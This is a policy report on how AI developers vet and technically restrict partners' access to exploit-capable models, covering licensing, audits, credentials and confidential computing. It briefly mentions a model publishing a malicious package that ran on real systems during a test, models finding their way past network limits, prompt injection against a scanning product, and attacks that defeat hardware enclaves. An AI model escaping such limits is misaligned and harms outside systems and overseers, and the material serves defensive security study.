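Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the directive cited national security and followed a disagreement over a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all customers because it would have been difficult to block only foreign nationals. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to policy consultant De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

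On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of government-approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted entities, but said it did not think this should become the long-term default. In both cases the government in effect decided who qualified, through a legal order to Anthropic and pressure on OpenAI.

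*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words. The order itself rules out mandatory licensing, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that the government has leverage over developers through procurement, research funding and export controls.

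In Anthropic's current program, the US government has a formal role only at the highest tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every applicant for that tier in depth with the government, but doesn't specify which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant. A good argument for involving the government is that an intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking testing company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic would be unlikely to discover from a business registry. However, the applicant may never learn what the agency believed about it, rightly or wrongly.

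### The dispute over discretion

Critics object mainly to decisions that outsiders can't check. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had access through the government's process, which had no published eligibility criteria. Access is commercially valuable, so choosing recipients in secret can reward connections. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* also warns that firms with existing relationships could crowd out those with greater need.

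In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to work with industry, but it never published clear criteria for joining. Most of the first members were large cloud and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain the requirements and process for joining. The memo proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment, and that the criteria be based on what an organization does.

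The argument for keeping vetting criteria confidential is that disclosure helps impostors. Someone who knows what reviewers look for can prepare the right documents, and a rejected applicant could learn from a detailed refusal what to fix before trying again. OpenAI's support staff can't reveal the checks behind a failed verification or override the result. Campus Technology makes a similar argument about the government's tests of the models themselves, since detailed benchmarks of offensive skill could give attackers a roadmap. The case for secrecy is stronger there because the tests, unlike a list of acceptable accreditations, contain dangerous knowledge.

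The argument that publishing criteria helps impostors holds for only some of the criteria on Anthropic's published list. An impostor who reads that a CREST accreditation counts still has to obtain one. The route for smaller firms is easier to exploit. A patient fraudster could register a company, put up a website, wait a year and forge a redacted report. Finding two certified testers would be harder, but the fraudster could deceive real testers about the work. Checking certificates with the issuer and phoning the client would help more than hiding the requirement.

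A developer can publish its criteria without publishing its methods for detecting fraud. De Mooy cites a precedent in export controls, where the government published the encryption strength at which rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. She also wants written reasons for decisions and an appeal to a separate authority, with narrow exceptions for national security. Her proposal concerns developers whose models the government restricts, and five Democratic senators also asked the administration about appeals for developers. Organizations that apply for access have at least as good a claim to these protections, since they usually have less influence and fewer lawyers.

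OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. It is unclear from the notice whether the error had let unqualified people in. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they were found ineligible when they reapplied. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reported that Anthropic had verified them immediately for its cyber program, while OpenAI refused them without explanation even though Persona had accepted their identity.

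Both complaints are unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have had good reasons in either case. But a process that can't correct mistakes also makes the developer worse at vetting, because the developer never learns which checks reject honest people. A second review by someone who didn't make the first decision would be a modest remedy, and need not reveal to the applicant how the fraud checks work.

### The cost to small and foreign organizations

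Anthropic's requirements are much easier for a large bank to meet than for a small consultancy, because the bank already has an annual report, an audit and managed laptops. A tester who works alone can get Defense Access as an individual, but Red Team Access is open only to organizations, and a one-person firm with no CVE credit or accreditation can't meet the requirement for two certified testers. Some of this disadvantage is unavoidable, since a firm that can't afford to secure its devices is a risk even if its owner is honest.

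Small organizations that need protection have different needs from small firms that want to test others' security. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Many of these organizations would probably be best served by a product that returns finished findings, since few rural hospitals are equipped to secure an exploit-writing model.

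Good security may not be enough for organizations outside the United States to qualify. Anthropic's June expansion reached beyond US companies, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA reportedly received access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Ten days later, the export-control directive barred foreign users regardless of their security controls. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access must now go through a review in which the US government takes part. OpenAI also doesn't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable.

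Excluding organizations also weakens security, because they still have systems to defend. RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries toward open-weight models, which anyone, including an attacker, can download and use without approval. It notes that Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The five senators likewise warned that unpredictable restrictions could send businesses and governments to Chinese alternatives.

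## What certificates and self-assessments prove

A bank's red team can support its application to Anthropic with a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The team itself attests to most other controls. Companies used such reports and certificates to reassure customers about ordinary business data long before AI developers offered access to models that can write exploits. Before relying on one, a developer needs to know who checked the organization and what they did and didn't check.

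### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management first describes its system and asserts that the controls meet the criteria. The auditor then tests that assertion.

A Type I report covers a single date. The auditor checks only that each control exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). Suppose a company's rule is to close an employee's account on the day the employee leaves. For Type I, the auditor might read the procedure and look at one example. For Type II, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the period and picks names from it at random. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations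 for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* points out that the company can't influence the choice.

Auditors who check random samples usually find common failures but often miss rare ones. If 100 people left a company and it forgot to close one of their accounts, an auditor who checks 25 of the departures has a one-in-four chance of finding it. That is fine for judging whether a company is generally well run, but less reassuring for an AI developer, because one forgotten account may be enough to reach a restricted model.

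The period a Type II report covers can also be short. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs. Type 2 Compliance* gives six months as the typical minimum, but Drata, which sells compliance software, notes that there is no fixed minimum and a company could technically choose five days. A developer that asks for one should therefore say how long a period it expects.

Management decides which system the auditor examines and which of five categories the audit covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and Bright Defense says that many organizations leave out confidentiality and privacy. Confidentiality covers how a company protects and destroys information it has promised to keep secret, so it is the category closest to a developer's worry about leaked exploits. The choice of system matters even more, because a bank could have a clean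 report on its payments platform while its red team works on laptops that the auditor never examined.

A company may also leave its subcontractors out of the audit, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the company expects it to have, but the auditor doesn't test them. This is reasonable when the subcontractor is a large cloud provider with its own SOC 2 report, but a small firm that runs the company's test servers may not have one. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls, but this requires the subcontractor to cooperate.

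SOC 2 has no pass mark. The auditor lists the tests that failed, known as exceptions, and judges whether they are serious enough to qualify the overall opinion. A company that closed three accounts late can still get a clean opinion, and a developer would find the late closures only in the full report, not in the badge on the company's website. The developer should also check when the period covered by the report ended. Companies often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", which is only management's statement that nothing important has changed.

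### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, an organization needs a management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying risks to its information, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the measures work. An outside certification body reviews the documents and then audits the system in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

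The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, which range from screening staff to preventing data leaks. An organization doesn't have to adopt them all, but it must compare its plans with the list and write a statement of applicability. This statement sets out the controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it left out the others. A company that writes no software, for example, can drop the control on secure coding. The auditor checks that these choices follow from the organization's assessment of its risks, but management decides how much risk to accept. As a result, two certified companies may have very different protection, and nobody can tell from the certificates alone. A certificate may also cover only one office or one service.

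This freedom suits a company protecting its own secrets better than one holding dangerous outputs. A leaked exploit mostly harms others, so a partner could rationally spend little on preventing a leak. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring partners to include restricted access and harm to outsiders in their risk assessment, and to hand over the statement of applicability with the certificate.

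### The Defense Department's 110 requirements

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gives its contractors much less choice. Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, called controlled unclassified information (CUI), have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the federal standards agency. The department uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements.

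For eight years, the US Defense Department mostly took contractors' word that they complied with the required cybersecurity standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. When the department's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022, all 10 were violating the standard. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking compliance. The table shows the scheme as the department planned it. The numbers of requirements come from the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

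| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with non-public contract information but no CUI | 15 | The contractor |
| 2 | Contractors with CUI | 110 | The contractor or, for more sensitive information, an accredited outside assessor |
| 3 | Contractors on high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers | The same 110 and 24 more | The government, after an outside assessor has confirmed a perfect Level 2 score |

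An outside assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected measures. The result is generally valid for three years. The US Defense Department's acquisition rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, also requires a company official to affirm every year that the company still complies. The official can sign without a new inspection, although the signature makes a false statement riskier for the company.

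The assessor marks each requirement as met or not met and gives partial credit only in limited cases. A requirement can still count as met despite a temporary deficiency, if the company has a plan for fixing it and shows progress, or despite a lasting exception that the company has described in its security plan.

Contractors must also impose the scheme on subcontractors that will handle the protected information, a duty called a flow-down. This closes a gap that a SOC 2 carve-out leaves open, because each of these subcontractors needs its own status under the scheme. But CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small suppliers whose work involves no CUI, in case it later does. An AI developer that made its partners responsible for their subcontractors' security could expect the partners to be similarly cautious, which would add costs for small firms that never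 have access to the model.

### How the score works

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points, and the assessor subtracts points for each unmet requirement. The point values in the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the official text of the rule, add up as follows.

| Points lost | Requirements | Examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Limiting access to authorized users; multi-factor authentication | 220 |
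| 3 | 14 | Screening staff; giving users no more access than they need | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | Training staff to recognize insider threats; separating duties | 51 |
| None | 1 | A written security plan, without which there is no score | 0 |

A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet. It loses five if the gap could let intruders seriously compromise the network or steal controlled unclassified information (CUI), three if the effect is confined, and one if it is limited or indirect. Only multi-factor authentication and encryption have partial credit, so a company that has implemented either one incompletely can lose three points instead of five. A company that had a security plan but met none of the requirements would lose 313 points and score −203.

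A company can get a conditional pass with a score of 88 out of 110 (80%). The rule on CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* limits each open gap to one point, except for incomplete encryption. A few one-point requirements can't stay open at all. The company has 180 days to close the gaps.

Under these conditions, a company can fail with a higher score than one that passes, so a developer shouldn't rank applicants by their scores. Suppose Company A has 22 gaps, all in one-point requirements where gaps are permitted. It scores 88 and passes conditionally. Company B's only gap is that it has multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else. It loses three points, scores 107 and fails. The rule is sensible, since a missing login control may be worse than many small gaps.

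The weights also suit protecting defense files better than controlling a dangerous model. Company A could lack both insider-threat training and separation of duties, a control that makes it harder for one person to do harm alone. A developer worried about a partner's own staff would probably not leave those two measures until later.

### A reported 104 and an actual −142

A self-assessment can be very wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the US Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls.

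MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena about its security. It then reported 57, 82 in October 2023, and 110 in May 2024. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million and admitted these facts. It also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside email host without making sure the host met the required standard.

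The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it wasn't complying when it asked for payment. The admitted facts don't settle whether the original score of 104 was a lie or a mistake. After July 2022, however, the company knew the score was wrong and didn't correct it for 11 months. An outside check may therefore achieve little if only the company that paid for it gets the result. A developer that asks for an independent assessment should get the result directly from the assessor, even if it is bad.

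MORSECORP's own head of security filed the lawsuit that led to the settlement, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. Under the False Claims Act, private people can sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for federal money and keep a share of what it recovers. The whistleblower received $851,000. A company that violates the act may owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty. These incentives are mostly missing when a partner misleads an AI developer, because no federal payment is involved, so an employee who notices a false attestation to Anthropic or OpenAI has less to gain from reporting it.

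One settlement can't show how common false scores are. The inspector general's review suggests that MORSECORP was not unusual in falling short, though it covered only 10 contractors. In 2024, the Justice Department also joined a case that accused Georgia Tech of submitting false scores under the same standard. A university's reputation for research is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that its computers are secure, which matters for the biology programs.

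### The return to self-assessment

CMMC was supposed to reduce this reliance on contractors' word. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments for Levels 1 and 2. In Phase II, from November 10, 2026, many contractors handling CUI would have needed an outside assessor. Government-led Level 3 assessments were due a year later, and the program was to be fully in force by November 2028.

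On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II of CMMC and the later milestones. Self-assessments are still required, and the government conducts selected assessments itself, according to the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The department also told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside or government assessments from existing contracts and calls for bids, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still protect the information.

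The department's main reason was the cost to small companies. It had estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. CSIS points out that much of that total is for security the government has required of contractors since 2017. Responses to the department's request for comments support this. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes reporting by Federal News Network, contractors often complained about software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, though some also named the assessor's fee.

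Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), she wants a scheme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security standards and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. At the end of October these were still options, and the department had set no new date.

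In the meantime, a contractor needs at least 88 points to post a Level 2 self-assessment, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. A company that honestly scores itself at 80 therefore has a strong incentive to overstate its score. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) expect contractors' own statements to face closer scrutiny in fraud cases, which may discourage some from inflating their scores. BDO also notes that outside assessors are still working, so careful contractors can get an assessment voluntarily.

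AI developers would face the same shortage of assessors. By late 2025, CMMC had only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had not shown that this would be enough. If even 100,000 of the users that Anthropic expects to need advanced cyber capabilities required an outside assessment, the 92 organizations would have to do an average of more than a thousand each. Independent assessment is realistic for the few partners with the most dangerous access, but probably not for everyone who wants help with cyber defense.

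### The Delve allegations

An outside check is only as reliable as the person who does it. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, writing as deepdelver, accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The whistleblower published leaked files in *Delve* and claimed that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. The allegations cover 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*.

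Delve denied the accusations, saying that it provides software and that independent auditors issue the final reports. If true, that would shift some of the responsibility to the auditors, but it would not show that they had done their job.

The number of similar reports suggests fraud but doesn't prove it. Compliance software relies on templates, so two small startups that use the same cloud provider may honestly end up with nearly the same system description. Identical test results would be harder to explain, especially if auditors had reached them before customers supplied any evidence. The accusations come from an anonymous person who may have a grievance. A developer should not assume that every Delve customer has poor security, but it can reasonably ask those customers for a new audit.

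Anthropic prefers to check a certificate with its issuer. This would expose a forgery but not a careless audit, because the auditor would confirm having issued the report. The underlying problem is that a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and many companies mainly want the report quickly to close a sale. Clarence Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, argues that customers have come to treat a SOC 2 report as a reason to stop asking questions.

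A developer could keep a list of auditors it accepts, or choose the auditor for its most sensitive partners. It could also ask to see some of the evidence behind an audit, such as the list of closed accounts. These steps take time, but they make it harder for an applicant to shop around for a lenient auditor.

### Whether certified organizations are safer

Imperfect certification could still predict fewer break-ins. The British government reports that organizations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. Basic measures such as prompt updates very likely explain some of that difference. But organizations that choose to get certified may have been more careful to begin with, so a developer can't attribute the whole difference to certification. A developer can also learn little from insurance claims about misuse that costs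 the partner nothing.

Certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, with websites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little checking, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a well-known site did. Sites certified by a competing program with somewhat stricter requirements were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without its seal.

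Edelman studied consumer websites, and a SOC 2 audit involves far more work than a web seal did, but the same incentives apply to organizations seeking access to restricted models. If developers accept a cheap certificate from a lenient issuer, the organizations that would fail a stricter review have the most reason to buy it.

### What the standards leave out

Even an honest and thorough audit under these standards would miss two of the dangers that matter most here. One is misuse by authorized staff, such as a penetration tester who asks the model for an exploit to sell. The standards address insiders to some extent. NIST SP 800-171, for example, requires companies to screen staff, keep logs and train people to notice warning signs. An assessor checks whether the company keeps and reviews its logs, but isn't required to test whether a reviewer could tell the request for an exploit from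 the tester's ordinary work.

These assessments can also miss a model's outputs. NIST SP 800-171 protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), and an exploit that a model writes for a commercial client normally isn't CUI. A defense contractor can therefore have a perfect score of 110 for one part of its network and keep the model's outputs in another part that nobody assessed. Under SOC 2 or ISO 27001, management could bring those outputs into scope by treating them as confidential, but neither standard requires a company to treat them as a special hazard. Neither specifies who may copy a working exploit, how long a partner may keep it, or whether the partner must delete it once everyone has installed the patch. A company could have a clean SOC 2 opinion, an ISO 27001 certificate and a perfect 800-171 score while its red team keeps exploits for unpatched software on a shared drive that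 none of the three assessments covered.

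## Technical limits on what a partner can do

A developer can set up access so that security depends less on the partner's care. It can enforce some limits itself because it issues the credentials, runs the servers and decides what its products return. Other limits apply on the partner's own laptops and networks, which the developer can't fully audit, so it usually has to rely on the partner's word that they are followed.

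### Logins that resist phishing

In a typical phishing attack, an employee types a password and a one-time code into a fake login page, and the thief enters both on the real site. A security key or passkey holds a secret that the employee never sees and so can't type anywhere. It also checks the site's address and won't use the secret on an imitation site, where the address doesn't match, as the data-software company Confluent explains in its documentation.

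OpenAI can check this directly for individuals because it handles their login. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI has required them to use a hardware-backed passkey since September 1, 2026. Unlike an ordinary passkey, which can sync between devices through a cloud account, a hardware-backed one stays on a physical security key. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, points out that this also makes a compromised account harder to resell. A member who wanted to sell access would have to hand over the physical key.

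Organizations are harder to check because their staff log in through the organization's own system, and the developer sees only that this system has authenticated them. Salesforce partly solves this by requiring the customer's system to report that the employee used a phishing-resistant method, according to Bitwarden's *Salesforce is enforcing phishing-resistant MFA*. An AI developer could require the same report in place of an attestation on the application form. A badly configured system could still send a false report, but the developer would get evidence at every login instead of only once.

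Thieves can get around a strong login by stealing the session after the employee has logged in, for example with malware on the laptop, or by abusing account recovery. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes settings that address both by shortening sessions, alerting users to new logins, and turning off recovery by email and text message. OpenAI's support staff can't restore accounts with these settings either, so an impostor can't persuade them to do it.

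### Keys that expire

Software can't tap a physical security key, so it usually identifies itself with an API key, a long secret that works for anyone who copies it. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key works. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a customer sets a key's lifetime when creating it, from three hours to no expiry, and can't change it afterward. Anthropic issues the keys, so it can verify that they meet a limit, such as seven days, without asking the partner.

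Expiry also helps with forgotten accounts, but tying each key to a person works better. A personal Anthropic key stops working when the partner removes its owner from the account. An older type of key belongs to a workspace, a separate section of the account, and keeps working after its creator leaves.

A key that expires after seven days does not stop a fast thief, who may need it for only an afternoon. It also does not stop a thief who keeps access to the server where the partner stores its keys and copies each new one.

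### Workload identity federation

Workload identity federation does away with the stored key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange that replaces it:

1. The partner's cloud platform gives the program a signed identity token, which states what the program is and where it runs.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the token with a rule that the partner's administrator has written.
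4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token, which lasts an hour by default. The program repeats the exchange before it expires.

The partner can set the lifetime to between one minute and 24 hours. According to SPIRL's *Anthropic Claude Federation*, Anthropic accepts each identity token only once, which also makes the token less useful to a thief than an API key.

Anthropic can confirm that a partner uses federation, but not that the partner has set it up well. A rule that matches too many programs gives all of them access. The partner may also keep a permanent cloud password that can produce identity tokens, and a thief who steals it can produce them too. If an old API key remains on a server, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores federation without warning. A developer can prevent this by refusing all API keys, as Anthropic does in its upper tiers.

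### How long a stolen credential works

The table shows how long a stolen credential works on average, depending on when the partner discovers the theft and revokes the credential. It assumes the thief copies the credential once, at a random moment in its lifetime. In the last column, the thief stays on the partner's server for 30 days and can copy or request new credentials.

| Credential | Longest possible use | Average, revoked after 30 days | Average, revoked after 1 day | Thief stays on the server for 30 days |
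|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | Until revoked | 30 days | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Seven-day key | 7 days | 3.5 days | 22 hours | 30 days |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 days |

The seven-day key helps a lot if a partner is slow to notice theft, but hardly at all if the partner notices within a day, because six times out of seven the stolen key has more than a day left. The one-hour token is much better in both cases, but an hour can be enough to do harm. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during a test ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

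None of the three measures helps if the thief stays on the server, so a developer that relies on short-lived tokens still has to care about the security of the partner's machines.

### Managed devices

On a company-managed device, the employer controls the software, installs updates and can erase the data if someone steals the device. Requiring these devices makes it harder for malware to take over a session and keeps staff from using the model on a family computer.

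Developers mostly rely on a partner's own attestation that its staff use employer-managed laptops. A signed statement from the device would be better, and Anthropic already accepts one for a different purpose. Its App Attest feature lets an iPhone or Mac app prove, through Apple, that it is an unmodified copy before it receives a one-hour token. This shows that the app is genuine, but not that an employer manages the laptop. A simpler test would be to ask an applicant to try logging in from a personal laptop during a video call and show that its login system blocks the attempt.

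A managed laptop can still be infected by malware that its security software doesn't recognize. It also does little to stop a dishonest employee, who can photograph the screen.

### Network limits

Outbound network limits restrict where the partner's machines can send data. An agent that can reach only the test network can't break into a stranger's server by mistake, and the limits also make it harder for malware on the same machine to send exploits out.

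The developer sees the requests that reach its own servers, but not the partner's other traffic. It could give the partner a small program that tries to contact an outside server from inside the test environment. If the message arrives, the limit on outside connections has failed, but if it doesn't, the developer would know only that this route is closed. Even so, the test might have caught the open connection at Irregular.

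Network limits also fail when data can be sent out through a permitted destination. A red team that lets its agent download code from GitHub may also be letting it upload code there. A model that keeps trying may also find a way past the limits that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Developers can enforce a different limit themselves by accepting requests only from approved internet addresses. A thief who copies a key then can't use it from any other address. This fails if the thief works through one of the partner's own machines, or if the approved address belongs to a service that outsiders also use.

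### Workspaces and seats

A large partner may have thousands of employees who use Claude and only a dozen who need it for exploits. Anthropic therefore doesn't let a partner turn on restricted access in its default workspace, and recommends a separate workspace for each tier. Someone who steals a key from the partner's customer-service chatbot then can't use it to reach the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also gives the same error whether a workspace doesn't exist or the account lacks access to it, so someone who guesses names, as the Discord group reportedly did in April, can't tell from the errors which ones are real.

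Seat caps limit the number of accounts a partner can have, and so how many people can misuse access or lose their credentials. They also force the partner to decide who needs access. Anthropic can count the accounts, but it can't easily tell how many people share one or send prompts through a colleague's script.

A seat cap also doesn't limit how much each user does. A workspace's rate limits restrict how fast its users can send requests. A developer could set them close to the partner's normal use, so that a thief couldn't run hundreds of agents at once. But a partner responding to an attack may suddenly need to send far more requests than usual.

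### Findings without the model

Claude Security limits access most, because the customer receives only findings and never prompts Mythos. Anthropic explained in August that customers apply suggested fixes using whichever models their organization already has, and that a person must approve every patch. Someone who stole a login could therefore see a list of flaws and order more scans, but could not prompt Mythos for an exploit.

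The developer can easily verify this limit when it runs the whole product itself, but when a security vendor builds the product, the developer has to test the interface.

The restrictions that provide this safety also prevent defenders from doing some useful work. They can't ask Mythos to prove that a flaw is exploitable, which is often the quickest way to persuade a busy software team to fix it. They can't ask it about a doubtful finding or have it attack a running system, where many flaws come from configuration rather than code. Malware analysis and incident response also require a conversation with the model, because each question depends on the previous answer. The restrictions matter little to a hospital that wants its software repaired, but they rule out most of what a penetration-testing firm would want to do.

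Mediated access has its own weaknesses. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository, and a list of that code's flaws would be useful to an attacker. The customer also controls the code that Mythos reads, so someone could try to steer the model through prompt injection. Anthropic says it has measures to keep the model on its intended task, but outsiders can't judge how well they work.

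### Weights on the partner's hardware

All these limits assume that the model runs on servers the partner doesn't control, but some organizations can't send their data to such servers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud division began offering Anthropic and OpenAI models inside customers' own data centers, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

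Confidential computing can prevent a customer from copying a model that runs in the customer's own building. The processor keeps the model encrypted in memory, with keys that the machine's operating system and administrators never have. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. An administrator can start or stop the model but can't read its weights.

The developer also needs to know that the enclave is real before it sends anything valuable. It can find out through remote attestation. Despite the name, this is different from the attestations that partners sign, because the evidence comes from the chip and not from a company official. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to UK Gov Secure AI infrastructure CFI* describes how a developer can use it to protect weights:

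1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key.
2. When the partner's machine starts, its chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result.
3. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the software is the approved version.
4. If everything matches, the developer releases the key to the enclave. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.

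The approved version can include the developer's safeguards and logging, so a partner that removed them would not get the key the next time the system started.

Speed is no longer a strong objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, though poorly configured ones lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection works. The protection also depends on the generation of chip. Nvidia's older H100 leaves the graphics processor's memory and its links to other processors unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt both.

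Physical access is the most serious weakness, and a partner that hosts the machine has it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false reports for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer while their own ran without protection. A developer that relied on those reports alone could have sent its own key to an unprotected machine.

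Existing processors are unlikely to be fixed soon. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because it never meant its enclaves to withstand physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying where the hardware is, or accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer systems that tie the report to a registered machine in a secured data center. Somebody must still check who can enter the room, so the developer still has to inspect the partner.

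Other limits remain even in a locked room:

- **Outsiders can't fully inspect the design.** Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how Nvidia's protection works because much of it is proprietary. They also point out that it depends on the enclave in the main processor, so breaking into that one undermines both.
- **The report covers the machine, not its users.** It shows which software started, but nothing about whether the person typing is a defender or a thief.
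- **A thief may not need the weights.** *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) warns that someone who can query a protected model may still be able to imitate it, by collecting enough of its answers.
- **The partner controls the power and the network.** It can cut the connection that the developer uses for monitoring. The developer can refuse to release the key after a restart, but a model that is already running may keep going.

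Better tools are at an early stage. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that today's enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries such as states. It proposes a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside and expose only a very small set of functions. Until better tools exist, a developer has good reason to keep its most dangerous models on its own servers or those of a trusted cloud company, and to make exceptions only for sites it has inspected.

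### The risk across many partners

Even a small risk per partner adds up. Suppose a program has 200 partners, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June 2026, and each has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes the model. If these risks are independent, the chance that all 200 partners avoid a compromise that year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 87%. For *n* partners that each have a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

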